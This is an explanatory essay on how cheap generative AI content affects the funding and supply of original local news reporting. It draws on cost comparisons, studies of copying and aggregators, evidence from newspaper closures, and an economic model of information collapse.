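# How near-zero-cost AI content affects the supply of original news reporting

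## Original reporting and how it has been paid for

Original reporting is news work that adds facts not previously public, through interviews, attendance at events, records or observation. News organizations pay reporters a salary to do this work, while generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, can restate their findings for a few cents or less. It is unclear whether this difference in cost leaves the public with more original reporting or less. The question matters most in local news, where the number of US journalists per resident is 81% below its 2002 level, according to a 2026 count by Rebuild Local News, a coalition that campaigns for public support of journalism.

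### From the meeting room to the AI answer

Suppose the council of a town of 30,000 people votes four to three to close a fire station. A reporter from the local paper sees one member change sides and asks him why afterwards. She also has a memo, obtained through a records request she filed a month earlier, in which the fire chief warned against the closure. Her story goes online that night. The council would have posted the vote on its own website eventually, but without her hardly anyone would know about the memo or the member's reasons.

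By breakfast, a radio station has read out a shortened version of the story and a regional website has rewritten it in 200 words. These are derivative articles, which restate published facts without adding new ones. Another website, which employs no reporters, has run the story through a language model and posted the result under an invented name. That version is both derivative and synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video produced by a generative AI model. At lunchtime a resident asks a chatbot why the fire station is closing and gets a four-sentence reply that mentions the vote, the switch and the memo. This is an AI answer, a reply that a chatbot or search engine writes from other people's pages and shows above links to those pages or instead of them.

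The resident may never learn where the facts came from. Pearce's *Who really pays to produce information?* describes a test in which Aengus Bridgman and Taylor Owen, of Canada's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, asked four leading chatbots about specific recent articles in the Canadian press. With web access, the chatbots covered enough of the original reporting to substitute for the article in 54 to 81% of cases. They linked to Canadian news sites in 29 to 69% of responses, but named the outlet that had done the reporting in only 1 to 16%.

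"Synthetic" and "derivative" have overlapping but different meanings. The radio station's version is derivative, but it was produced entirely by people. If the reporter had dictated her notes to a language model and let it draft the article, the text would be synthetic, but the reporting would still be original because the article would include the memo and the corridor interview.

*Assessing Local Journalism* (Napoli, Weber et al., 2018) covers a random sample of 100 US communities of 20,000 to 300,000 people. It analyzes more than 16,000 stories from the home pages of local outlets, and the pages one click away, archived on seven days in the summer of 2016. Of these stories, 43% were original and about 17% were about the municipality itself. Twelve of the communities had no original stories. Coders counted a story as original if it carried the byline of the outlet's own reporter, or if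 nothing marked it as a repost. A press release rewritten under a staff byline would pass that test, so 43% probably overstates the share of stories that contained new facts. Most of what local outlets put online was therefore already derivative years before generative AI.

Much of the remaining original reporting comes from newspapers. *We read thousands of articles by local news outlets across the country* describes research in more than a dozen US markets by the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit newsrooms. Where a daily paper survives, it often produces the most original local reporting, even after deep staff cuts, because it employs more reporters than other outlets and text is cheaper to produce than television or radio. When the paper cuts reporters, aggregators have less to collect and broadcasters must rely on their own teams or national material.

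### Why the facts are hard to sell

A newspaper pays the same for a reporter's evening of work whether ten people read the story or ten thousand. Economists call the cost of producing a story before anyone reads it the first-copy cost. Serving the story to one more reader online adds almost nothing to that cost, but the publisher still needs a large audience or a few generous payers to recover it.

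Once the story is published, the facts in it behave as a public good, because one person can use them without using them up and it is hard to exclude people who do not pay. A resident who learns that the fire chief objected does not stop the neighbours from learning it too. A paywall can restrict access to the reporter's wording, but it cannot stop a subscriber from telling other people what the memo says.

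The result is free-riding, which means benefiting from something others paid to produce without sharing its cost. The term does not imply theft. The radio station and the chatbot's owner free-ride, as do residents who never open the paper but gain if the council spends more carefully with a reporter in the room. Napoli and colleagues cite research linking the loss of local newspapers to higher government costs, which hurt readers and non-readers alike.

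### Advertising, readers and grants

Newspapers have covered their first-copy costs from three places: advertisers, readers, and donors or governments.

Advertising did the most to hide the problem. A car dealer who bought a quarter page wanted to reach the households that took the paper, and did not care whether they bought it for the council report, the football or the second-hand furniture ads. Because the publisher sold these as one bundle and pooled the money, it could use what popular stories earned to pay for a council reporter whose work few people would have bought on its own.

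Stories that attract traffic and stories that serve a civic purpose tend to differ. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises academic research for reporters, describes a study of two news organisations by Tom Arenberg and Wilson Lowrey of the University of Alabama. Arenberg said that the need for traffic and the civic mission sometimes go hand in hand, but "most times they don't." The American Journalism Project found the same tension in its markets. Professional sport made up more than half the output of the main newspapers, and crime and entertainment reliably drew clicks. One large newsroom claimed more than five times as many unique visitors as its market has inhabitants, partly because its crime headlines attract readers across the country.

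The internet broke up the newspaper bundle. Napoli and colleagues recount how online platforms drew away classified advertisements, and social media companies such as Facebook then took local and national advertising. A reader who arrives at a single article from a search result sees only the advertisements on that page before leaving, so football coverage now does little to fund reporting on the local council.

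Readers' payments alone have rarely covered the cost of original reporting. Finneman calculates in *You likely paid 85 cents for this newspaper. It's not enough* that subscribers to one local weekly paid $44 a year, or 85 cents an issue, for a paper that took hundreds of hours of labour each week. Subscriptions can cover more of the cost where the price is higher and the city is large. The Baltimore Banner, launched in 2022, has 100 journalists and 82,000 paying subscribers according to Rebuild Local News, or 820 per journalist. But it is a nonprofit and also takes donations.

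Grants and public money make up the rest. In the early United States, the post office carried newspapers at rates far below cost. Six states have passed laws that channelled over $129 million to local reporting between 2020 and 2025, according to Rebuild Local News. Illinois now gives newsrooms a refundable tax credit for employing journalists, which has supported over 260 jobs with more than $4 million, or about $15,000 a job. Report for America, a charitable programme that places journalists in local newsrooms, contributed to about 100,000 stories in its first eight years, according to Poynter (2025).

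### What a reported article costs, and what a generated one costs

A rough estimate of the gap starts with a reporter's pay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay for news analysts, reporters and journalists at $62,200 a year in May 2025. The employer also covers payroll taxes, benefits, a desk and a share of an editor's time. These costs vary by newsroom, so the calculation below uses an assumed 50% of salary, for a total of $93,300.

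The number of stories a reporter writes varies even more. Nonprofit newsrooms are at the low end, since many do investigative or analytical work. The Institute for Nonprofit News' *INN Index 2025* (2025) estimates that the institute's members employed 4,650 people in 2024, about 70% of them in editorial or news roles, and that nearly 400 digital-first outlets produced about 230,000 stories. That is roughly 71 stories a year for each editorial worker, editors included. MediaPost's *Jaded Journalists* reports that in an early 2024 survey of 1,106 journalists by Muck Rack, which sells media databases, 64% handled at least one story a day. One a day is 240 a year, assuming 48 five-day weeks. The News-Graphic of Georgetown, Kentucky, which has five people in its newsroom, is at the high end. Its editor told CJR, the Columbia Journalism Review, that he urges each reporter to write three stories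 for each of the paper's three issues a week, or 432 over 48 weeks.

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb of 0.75 English words per token, so a 600-word article is about 800 tokens. In late November 2026, OpenAI charged $40 per million output tokens for its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and $10 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its lowest price in September was 50 cents, for the small model GPT-6 Luna.

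| Article of 600 words | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, nonprofit pace | 71 stories a year | $1,314 |
| Reported, one each working day | 240 stories a year | $389 |
| Reported, Georgetown pace | 432 stories a year | $216 |
| Generated, GPT-6.2 Astra | 800 output tokens | 3.2 cents |
| Generated, GPT-6.2 Sol | 800 output tokens | 0.8 cents |
| Generated, GPT-6 Luna | 800 output tokens | 0.04 cents |

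The daily reporter's story costs about 12,000 times as much as the same length of text from OpenAI's best public model. The gap stays large under other assumptions. Without overhead, the reported story still costs $259. If the model first runs a web search (one cent) and reads a typical web page of 2,500 tokens (two cents), the generated article costs 6.2 cents. Some models also reason before they write, and that reasoning is billed as output, which can multiply the cost several times but still leaves it well under a dollar.

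The ratio leaves out several costs, however, including checking. At the same pay and overhead, an hour of a journalist's time costs about $49, so an editor who spends fifteen minutes verifying a generated article adds $12, nearly 200 times the cost of searching, reading and writing. That reduces the ratio from thousands to about thirty, so generated articles are close to free only for publishers who don't check them. Both kinds of article also need hosting and a way to reach readers, which may cost more than the text if the site is unknown. Token prices also exclude the risk that a false statement about a named person can lead to a defamation suit.

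Reporting costs are just as uneven, and an average hides the expensive stories. The Post and Courier, a newspaper in South Carolina, ran a box headed "What it cost" with each instalment of its investigative series "Uncovered". The first instalment cost $38,000 in staff time, public-records fees and travel, according to an item that appears with Nieman Lab's *The Conversation is trying to make its academia-fueled model work*. That would pay for nearly a hundred daily stories.

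The $389 pays for finding out that the fire chief wrote a memo and for writing the 600 words, while the 3.2 cents pays only for the writing. The model can mention the memo only if somebody has already published what it says.

### Where AI touches the supply of reporting

AI could alter the amount of original reporting by three routes, and they do not all point the same way.

One way AI answers can reduce funding for reporting is by reducing visits to news sites. A resident who has read the chatbot's four-sentence answer has less reason to open the newspaper's page. If she doesn't, the paper can't show her advertisements or try to sell her a subscription. Google's version, the AI Overview, has appeared by default at the top of US search results since May 2024. Google told users it was for times when "you don't have time to piece together all the information you need", according to Public Knowledge's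 *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*. Newsrooms that rely on grants are also hurt by losing visitors because, as Pearce points out, they use their audience to justify their funding.

Cheap synthetic articles also compete with reported ones for the same readers and advertising. A website like the one that ran the fire station story through a language model costs so little to run that it can survive on advertising income too small to pay a reporter for one evening at the council.

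The remaining route is the newsroom's own use of AI, which makes reporting cheaper. Cision, a company that serves the public relations industry, surveyed 1,899 journalists in 19 countries and territories for its *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026). It found that 43% used generative AI for research or fact-checking, 41% for transcribing or summarising interviews and audio, and 27% for creating content. About a fifth did not use it. At OpenAI's list price, a transcript of a two-hour council meeting costs 54 cents, so one reporter could follow several councils that post recordings and go in person only when something is about to happen. The transcript would include the vote on the fire station but not what people said outside the meeting.

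An owner can spend such savings on more reporting or take them as profit and employ fewer people. If a newsroom loses a tenth of its reporters because visits and advertising have fallen, while AI tools let each remaining reporter cover a tenth more, its output falls by 1%. Output would fall by 12% if the newsroom lost a fifth of its reporters instead, and would rise by 8% if it lost a tenth but the tools let each remaining reporter cover a fifth more.

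## Why news is copied freely and too little of it is produced

A publisher deciding whether to send a reporter to a town council meeting compares the cost of the reporter with what the paper will earn from the story, and gives little weight to what the town will gain. The paper earns less than the town gains because rivals can copy the story before the paper has recovered the cost of producing it, and because many people who benefit from the story never read it. Economists therefore expect publishers to produce less original reporting than the public would choose if it paid for reporting collectively. Both problems existed before generative AI, so researchers have been able to measure them in its absence.

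### Copying among French news sites

For *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected almost everything the main French news outlets published online in 2013. The 86 outlets included 35 local dailies, the national papers, broadcasters, online-only sites and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). Together with Reuters' French dispatches, their output came to about 2.55 million documents.

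Software then grouped the documents by event, comparing the words in each article, with more weight on rare ones, and clustering similar articles published close together in time. Only clusters with more than ten documents from at least two outlets were kept, which left 25,215 events and a third of the documents. A separate program searched each article for passages of at least 100 characters that had appeared word for word in an earlier article on the same event. An article's originality rate is the share of its text outside these passages.

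Stories spread quickly. On average the second outlet published 169 minutes after the first, but half of the stories had a second version within 22 minutes and a quarter had one within about four minutes. Some outlets posted AFP dispatches automatically.

Only 32.6% of the text published about these events was original. On average, each original passage was copied elsewhere about twice.

That figure exaggerates free-riding. Outlets pay AFP and Reuters for the right to reprint their dispatches, and excluding agency text raised the original share to 69%. Also, 84.5% of the events began with information from a government, the police, a company, a sports fixture or a similar public source. Only 7% began with an outlet's exclusive reporting, and 1.3% with an investigation. However, the program missed any outlet that reworded a rival's scoop, so the study provides little evidence of how often outlets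 copied facts without copying the wording.

Excluding agencies, only 3.4% of documents named the competitor whose text they reused, although French law permits quotation only if the writer names the source.

### How far readers reward the original

Copying costs the originator money only if people read the copy instead of the original. Cagé and colleagues estimate that original passages received between 45% and 61% of the reading, compared with about a third if readers had divided their attention evenly over all the text.

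The study had daily page views for each site but not for each article, so it used shares on Facebook and Twitter as a stand-in. It checked this measure against five months of records from Le Monde, in which shares and views were closely correlated. Among articles on the same event, after adjusting for date and outlet, an article with an originality rate 50 percentage points higher had about 40% more Facebook shares, 17% more activity on Twitter and 45% more estimated views.

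The pattern holds across several ways of defining events and estimating views, but it is less certain that originality causes the extra readership. An article with more text of its own may also be better written or more prominent on the site, and the people who share news online are a young minority of those who read it. The extra views also may not cover a story's cost. The study cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that a visit to a European newspaper's site was worth 4 to 8 euro cents. If a euro is treated as a dollar, a $389 story would need roughly 4,900 to 9,700 visits to break even on that income. The higher figure is about a third of the population of the fire station town, which has 30,000 people.

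A small model in the paper explains why readers might switch to the original. Each reader gets some extra value, *u*, from staying with a favourite outlet. Each also puts a value, *v*, on reading original work, which varies evenly across readers from zero to twice the average, *v̄*. A copy provides a fraction *q* of the original's value. A reader whose favourite outlet carries the copy stays there if *u* + *qv* is greater than *v*, so the share who leave for the original is

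1 − *u* / (2*v̄*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose *u* is half of *v̄*. Two-thirds of these readers switch if the copy is a quarter as good as the original, half switch if it is half as good, and none switch if it is three-quarters as good. The originator's reward therefore depends heavily on copies being poor. Copies were poor in 2013, when rivals that copied an article reproduced 24% of its text on average and seldom took the photographs or graphics.

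### What AI changes about copying

Faster copying probably matters least, since big stories already spread within minutes in 2013. But only a fifth of local papers' documents fell into the events that Cagé and colleagues studied, largely because no other outlet covered the same local affairs. A rival that wanted a local council story had to pay someone to rewrite it, which often wasn't worth the trouble. A language model removes most of that cost, and a chatbot can wait to write its version until a resident asks.

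AI also makes copies more complete. In the Canadian test, chatbots with web access could replace the article more often than not. In the French model, this raises *q*, and the damage grows as *q* rises. With the same numbers as before, the originator loses a sixth of the readers in question when the copy improves from a quarter to half as good as the original, and the remaining half when it improves to three-quarters as good.

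Even before AI answers dropped the source's name, French outlets hardly ever credited their competitors. But their readers in 2013 could still see several versions of a story in a search result or social media feed and pick one. An AI answer merges the versions into a single text, so readers can't choose between them. In France, outlets that produced more original work had larger audiences, and the authors think reputation explains much of this. Weighting the text only by the size of each site's audience, without looking at which articles people preferred, raised the original share from 32.5% to 45.4%. Readers of AI answers can't come to prefer an outlet for its reporting if they don't know that it found the story.

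Some reporting would survive even perfect copying, because owners who want political influence may be glad to see their stories spread, and publicly funded broadcasters have duties other than profit. In the French data, 39.5% of public outlets' text was original, compared with 31.6% for private outlets. A commercial local paper has neither public funding nor an owner seeking political influence.

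### Benefits to people who never read the story

Even a paper that nobody copied would collect only part of what its reporting is worth. The economist James T. Hamilton tried to estimate the rest in his book *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), and CJR's *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017) describes one of his cases. In 2008 the News & Observer, a North Carolina newspaper, ran a series on the state's probation system. Its reporters found that courts had convicted 580 probationers of killing someone between 2000 and 2008. The series took six months and cost $216,500, and in response the state changed its probation staff, laws and spending.

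Hamilton estimates that each dollar the paper spent produced $287 in net benefits in the first full year of the reforms, or about $62 million in all. Those benefits went to people across the state, but only 6% of its households paid for the print paper. By his calculation, a tenth of the benefits would have let the paper nearly double its newsroom.

FuJo's *Investigative Journalists As Democracy's Detectives* sets out the arithmetic behind Hamilton's estimate for a Washington Post series on police shootings. Hamilton credits the series with eight fewer deaths and values each at $9.2 million, the figure US regulators used, for a total of $73.6 million. He subtracts the $4.2 million that the police spent on extra training and divides the rest by the $487,000 cost of the reporting, which gives a return of more than $140 for each dollar. This depends on crediting the Post with preventing all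 eight deaths. If the series had prevented only one and the police had spent the same on training, the return would be about $10 for each dollar. The city would still gain, but the newspaper would receive none of that return.

These are also exceptional stories. Hamilton analyzed about 12,000 entries to the prize contests of Investigative Reporters and Editors, a journalists' association, from 1979 to 2010. In nearly 15% of the entries, journalists reported that their work had led to an investigation by someone else, and in slightly more than 1%, that it had led to a new law. Journalists enter their best work for prizes, so the shares for ordinary reporting must be lower. The cases show that a single story can be worth hundreds of times as much to the public as it cost to produce, but nobody has a good estimate of the return on an average story.

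In an interview with ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Hamilton concludes that society should pay for reporting until one more story costs as much as it is worth to everyone combined, and that the market alone will fund much less than that. This is the usual economic argument for subsidy.

### What happens when a newspaper closes

Researchers can also measure the outside benefit by what a community loses when its paper closes. The most careful work looks at the interest that US cities and counties pay on their bonds. Lenders charge more when they suspect waste or can't see how officials are spending the money.

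*Financing dies in darkness* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) compares bonds from 204 counties that lost a daily newspaper between 1996 and 2015 with bonds issued by other counties in the same state and year. It adjusts for each bond's size, maturity and credit rating and for local population, income and employment. From three years after a closure, new bonds in the affected counties paid 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) more interest. The increase was 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which a borrower repays from the income of a particular project such as a hospital.

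The study's best-known figure, an extra $650,000 per bond issue, is based on an increase of 10 basis points on a $65 million issue over ten years. At the average increase of 5.5 basis points, the extra cost is about $360,000. The study also uses "closure" loosely. Of the 296 dailies that dropped out of the data, 152 had cut back to fewer than four days a week, while 68 had shut or been absorbed by another newspaper. According to the study, leaving out the newspapers that only cut back does not change the main results much.

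Economic decline could cost a town both its newspaper and the confidence of its lenders, but it does not seem to explain the whole rise in borrowing costs after a paper closes. Borrowing costs rose 7.3 basis points more in counties that lost a paper than in matched neighbouring counties of similar population that kept theirs. The increase was 10.3 points in counties that had three or fewer papers to begin with. There was no significant effect in counties that had more than three, where a general economic decline should have raised borrowing costs just the same.

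Their remaining test uses the spread of the classified advertising site Craigslist, which arrived in different places at different times and made a newspaper closure about ten percentage points more likely. The closures it caused raised bond yields by four to six basis points. The test assumes that Craigslist affected bonds only by closing newspapers, which isn't quite right, because it also took advertising from papers that survived with fewer reporters. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from cuts at surviving papers, though that would still be a cost of lost reporting.

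Together, the tests are strong evidence that losing a daily paper raises borrowing costs a little. The reason is less certain. After a closure, counties had about four more government employees per 1,000 residents, and their deficits were about $53 higher per resident. The authors interpret this as waste that a newspaper would have discouraged, though some of the extra staff may have provided services that residents wanted.

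They also asked whether the internet had filled the gap, and found that closures did as much damage in states with high internet use as in those with low use. Their data end in 2015, and they describe online outlets of that period as mostly passing on information that others had produced.

Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* uses these results to estimate the cost nationwide. The campaign group applies an 8.6-point premium to news deserts, which are counties with no locally based source of news. This estimate is much less reliable than the results it is based on, because Gao and colleagues excluded counties that had no daily paper at any time during their study period. Their study therefore doesn't show how much a paper would have saved those counties.

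The closure of the Cincinnati Post in 2007 offers useful evidence of how losing a newspaper affects politics. The Post, which sold about 25,000 copies, closed when a 30-year agreement with its larger rival, the Cincinnati Enquirer, ran out. The contract had fixed the date decades in advance, so a sudden local slump is unlikely to have caused both the closure and the political changes that followed. Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido found that voter turnout and campaign spending fell in the areas that had relied most on the Post, as Gao and colleagues report. They also found that incumbents were more likely to stay in office where newspapers competed less. The study's design is good, but a single closure is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere or whether it would last.

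The town of Bell, near Los Angeles, shows what can go wrong, though it is only an anecdote. Its local newspaper closed in the late 1990s. The town manager started in 1993 on a salary of $72,000, and by 2010 his pay had reached $787,637. Residents had tried and failed to interest the media. Los Angeles Times reporters exposed the scandal when they investigated salaries in the town, and prosecutors then charged eight officials with stealing $5.5 million.

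### Intermediaries can also send readers

A service that lists other people's stories can cost the producer visits, but it can also bring in new readers. Economists call the loss the *substitution effect* and the gain the *expansion effect*. The loss comes from people who read the headline or summary on the service and go no further. The gain comes from people who click on a story or outlet they would not otherwise have found. The producer benefits overall if the expansion effect is larger.

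Spain became a natural experiment in December 2014, when Google closed Google News there rather than pay publishers for linking to their news, as a Spanish law would have required. According to Owen (2022), the service returned in June 2022, after Spain had overturned the law.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, compared people who had used Google News with similar people who had not. An earlier version of the study, catalogued by Copyright Evidence as *Athey, Mobius and Pal (2017)*, used the browsing records of more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products and had agreed to share them. After Google News closed in Spain, its former users read about 20% less news and viewed 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites, and small publishers lost the most. Former users read less breaking news, less hard news and fewer stories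 that their favourite outlets did not cover well, as one would expect if Google News had been helping them find such stories.

Calzada and Gil (2016) found a similar result in publishers' traffic. In a column for VoxEU, an economics site, they describe comparing daily visits to 50 Spanish outlets with visits to outlets in France, Germany, Italy and Portugal. In the published version, *What Do News Aggregators Do*, they estimate that visits fell by 8 to 14%. Two teams with different data thus found that the expansion effect was larger.

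The publishers' trade association News Media Alliance, however, argues in *Google News Shutdown Not Such a Bad Thing in Spain* that the closure barely affected the Spanish publishers it examined, based on public traffic data. The association campaigns for payment from platforms, so it has a stake in this conclusion, as Google does in the opposite one. The two academic studies have the better method because they use a comparison group to separate the effect of the closure from other changes in traffic.

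The evidence from other disputes is more mixed. In Germany, Google News began to require publishers' permission in October 2014. Calzada and Gil found no significant loss of visits for the outlets that opted out as a group, but an 8% loss for those owned by Axel Springer, a large publisher. In the United States, Google News temporarily stopped carrying stories from the Associated Press, a news agency, while Yahoo News kept them. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found in *Content aggregation by platforms* (2017) that, during this period, Google News users went on to visit fewer other news sites than Yahoo News users did.

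These results may not carry over to AI answers. A headline with a link leaves most of the facts on the publisher's page, but an AI answer may give the facts as well, so the reader has less reason to click. Suppose 1,000 people search for news of the fire station, and 100 of them would have visited the paper's site anyway. A headline and link might satisfy 30 of those 100 without a visit but draw in 50 of the other 900, so the paper gets 120 visits. An AI answer might satisfy 60 of the 100 and draw in only 10 of the others, which leaves 50 visits. The numbers are invented, but both kinds of service take away some visits and bring in others, and changes in the size of these effects can turn a gain into a loss. Experiments on AI answers are a better guide to the real numbers than the Spanish case.

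Small publishers have the most at stake. They lost the most readers when Google News left Spain, presumably because fewer people go directly to their sites. A local paper that depends on links for new readers would struggle to attract them if search engines and chatbots replaced those links with complete answers.

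## A model of how AI could shrink the stock of news

If residents get the fire station story from a chatbot, the local paper earns less and can afford less reporting, which leaves the chatbot with fewer new facts to pass on. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) build a small mathematical model of this loop in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*. They ask whether people end up better informed when AI spreads news more efficiently but takes visits away from the outlets that produce it.

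The model has two versions. In the simpler one, outlets publish only true content. In the other, they can also publish falsehoods, which cost less to make. In Ethosfera's 2026 interview *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz says he thinks the world today resembles the second version. The simpler version is therefore a benchmark that isolates the effect of lost visits, which can reduce the stock of news to zero even without false content.

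### What adds to the stock and what wears it away

The stock, *Q*, is all the information in circulation that is still useful. It loses value at a rate *δ* (delta) because the world changes. For example, last year's council budget is less useful to a resident once the council has passed a new one. Outlets add a flow of new information, *I*. The stock grows when *I* is larger than *δQ* and shrinks when it is smaller.

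The size of the flow depends on what outlets earn from visits. The time people spend on news rises with the amount of news, but more slowly. Total time is *v* × *I*^*σ*, where *v* is the value of new information to readers and *σ* (sigma) lies between 0 and 1. Each outlet attracts a share of that time equal to its share of the new information. But people spend a fraction *λ* (lambda) of the time, called the intermediated share, with AI services or platforms instead of on outlets' own pages. Outlets earn revenue only from the remaining 1 − *λ*.

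An outlet that produces an amount *i* of new information pays (*c*/*ε*) × *i*^*ε*. Here *c* sets the general level of costs, and *ε* (epsilon) is greater than 1, so each extra piece of reporting costs more than the last. The outlet keeps adding reporting until one more unit costs as much as it earns. One more unit earns (1 − *λ*)*v* × *I*^(*σ*−1) and costs *c* × *i*^(*ε*−1). The authors treat all outlets as identical and set their combined size to one, so *i* equals *I*, and

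(1 − *λ*)*v* × *I*^(*σ*−1) = *c* × *I*^(*ε*−1)

which rearranges to *I* = [(1 − *λ*)*v*/*c*]^(1/(*ε*−*σ*)). Subtracting decay gives the law of motion, the equation for how fast the stock changes over time:

d*Q*/d*t* = [(1 − *λ*)*v*/*c*]^(1/(*ε*−*σ*)) − *δQ*

A higher *λ* always reduces the flow. The effect of *v*/*c*, the value of new information relative to the cost of producing it, depends on how much people already know.

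When the stock is very small, reporting is expensive and has little value. A reporter who arrives in a town with no record of past budgets, lawsuits or promises doesn't know what to ask the fire chief, and readers without that background can do little with the answer. From there, each addition to the stock makes the next story easier to get and more useful, so *v*/*c* rises. When the stock is large, the easy stories have already run and readers gain little from one more, so *v*/*c* falls. By assumption, the ratio approaches zero at both ends.

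### The stable stock and the tipping point

To draw their graphs, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet picked values for the parameters. They did not estimate them from data, and the units of *Q* are arbitrary, so only proportions and the general pattern mean anything. They set *ε* = 1.5, *σ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.75, and

*v*/*c* = (*γQ*)³ × *e*^(−0.6*γQ*)

where *e* is the constant 2.718 and *γ* (gamma) measures how efficiently information spreads. With *γ* = 1, the ratio is 0.5 at a stock of 1, peaks at 6.2 at a stock of 5, and is back down to 2.5 at a stock of 10.

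Since *ε* − *σ* = 1, the exponent in the law of motion disappears. The stock holds steady when new information exactly replaces what decays:

(1 − *λ*) × *Q*³ × *e*^(−0.6*Q*) = 0.75*Q*

A stock of zero always satisfies this equation. Dividing both sides by *Q* and by 1 − *λ* gives the other solutions:

*Q*² × *e*^(−0.6*Q*) = 0.75/(1 − *λ*)

If *λ* = 0.2, people spend a fifth of their news time with intermediaries, and the right-hand side is 0.75/0.8 = 0.9375. At *Q* = 6.2, the left-hand side is 38.44 × 0.0242 = 0.93, which is slightly too low. The solutions are about *Q* = 6.18 and *Q* = 1.53.

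The upper solution is stable because a stock a little above 6.2 decays faster than outlets replenish it, and a stock a little below grows back. The lower solution is a tipping point. At a stock of 3, outlets add 3.6 per period while 2.25 decays, so the stock climbs towards 6.2. At a stock of 1, outlets add only 0.44 while 0.75 decays. The stock then shrinks, which makes reporting even less worthwhile, and it keeps shrinking to zero. The paper calls this end state information collapse, in which no new information appears and the old information has lost its value.

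If *λ* rises to 0.4, the right-hand side becomes 1.25 and the two solutions move closer together, to 4.98 and 2.10. The time people spend on outlets' own pages falls by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, and the stable stock falls by 19%.

The decline ends abruptly. The left-hand side, *Q*² × *e*^(−0.6*Q*), is largest at *Q* = 2/0.6 = 3.33, where it equals 1.504. Once *λ* passes 0.501, 0.75/(1 − *λ*) is greater than that, so no positive solution exists and the only steady state is zero. At *λ* = 0.5 the stable stock is still 3.5, more than half its original level. An observer could not tell from the size of the stock that the threshold was near, but might be able to tell from its growing sensitivity to small changes in *λ*.

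The tipping point also explains why a temporary shock can do permanent damage. Suppose the stock starts at 6.2, and *λ* jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 for a while and then returns to 0.2, perhaps because a new law or a licensing deal sends readers back. In a numerical solution of the law of motion, the stock takes about six and a half periods to fall to the tipping point of 1.53. If *λ* returns to 0.2 after six periods, the stock recovers fully, but if it returns after seven, the stock keeps falling to zero. Similarly, if a town's paper closes in a bad year, a new one may not open when conditions improve.

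### When news spreads faster

AI also makes information easier to find and digest, which the model represents as a rise in *γ*. This lowers outlets' costs, because their reporters can find and process existing information more easily. But it also makes being first with new information less valuable, because everyone else will have it almost at once. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say that either effect on reporting could be stronger.

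Under the paper's formula, the size of the stock determines which effect is larger. Raising *γ* from 1 to 1.4 increases production when the stock is below about 4.2 and reduces it above that. At the starting stock of 6.2, outlets cut production by 38%.

What matters to readers is not the stock but the part they can draw on, which the authors measure as *γQ*. They compare the stock to a pie and *γ* to the share of it that a person can eat. Writing *x* for *γQ*, the steady-state condition becomes

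(1 − *λ*) × *γ* × *x*² × *e*^(−0.6*x*) = 0.75

With *λ* = 0.2 and *γ* = 1.4, the term *x*² × *e*^(−0.6*x*) must equal 0.75/1.12 = 0.67, so *x* is 7.29 and the stock is 7.29/1.4 = 5.21. The amount of news people can reach is 6.2 before AI arrives. It jumps to 8.6 when AI arrives, because people have better access to a stock that hasn't yet shrunk, and then falls to 7.3 as outlets produce less. Judging AI by the first few periods would therefore overstate its benefit, but people can still reach more news than they could before AI.

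If AI also takes visits, people can reach less news than they could at the start, despite the better technology. With *γ* = 1.4 and *λ* = 0.5, *x*² × *e*^(−0.6*x*) must equal 0.75/0.7 = 1.07, which gives a stock of 4.05 and *x* = 5.67, compared with 6.2 at the start.

| Efficiency *γ* | Intermediated share *λ* | Stable stock *Q* | What people can reach, *γQ* | Stock below which news collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
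| 1 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | none | 0 | any |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 1.2 |

In a formal response to the paper, *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*, the University of British Columbia economist Wei Li (2025) asked for a threshold that would show when the harm from lost attention outweighs the gain from better access. This calibration has a simple one. In the last equation, *λ* and *γ* appear only as the product (1 − *λ*) × *γ*, so people can reach more than before if that product rises and less if it falls. The product starts at 0.8. With *γ* at 1.4, it falls back to 0.8 when *λ* reaches 0.43. An AI that spreads information 40% more efficiently therefore leaves people able to reach less than before if it raises the intermediated share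 from 20% to more than 43%.

That result depends on whether the formula is *γQ*³ or (*γQ*)³. The paper's footnote prints *γQ*³, but its main text makes value and cost depend on *γQ*, which requires (*γQ*)³. Under the printed formula, the same rise in *γ* with *λ* at 0.2 would cut the stock to 3.4 and what people can reach to 4.7, a clear loss. The choice of formula also determines whether faster spread brings collapse closer. Raising *γ* to 1.4 moves the collapse threshold for *λ* up from 0.50 to 0.64 with the brackets, but down to 0.30 without them. The paper's statement that a higher *γ* could contribute to collapse is therefore true only of formulas like the printed one. Nobody knows which formula is closer to how newsrooms respond, so the model's conclusion about *λ* is much firmer than anything it implies about *γ*.

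### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Stiglitz had found something similar in financial markets decades earlier. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, his 1980 paper with Grossman, describes traders choosing between a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return depends on chance, and traders can pay to learn the rest. When the news is good, traders who paid for it buy the asset, and its price rises. Other traders can then infer the news from the price for free. As more traders pay, the price reveals more of the news, and each of them gains less from paying.

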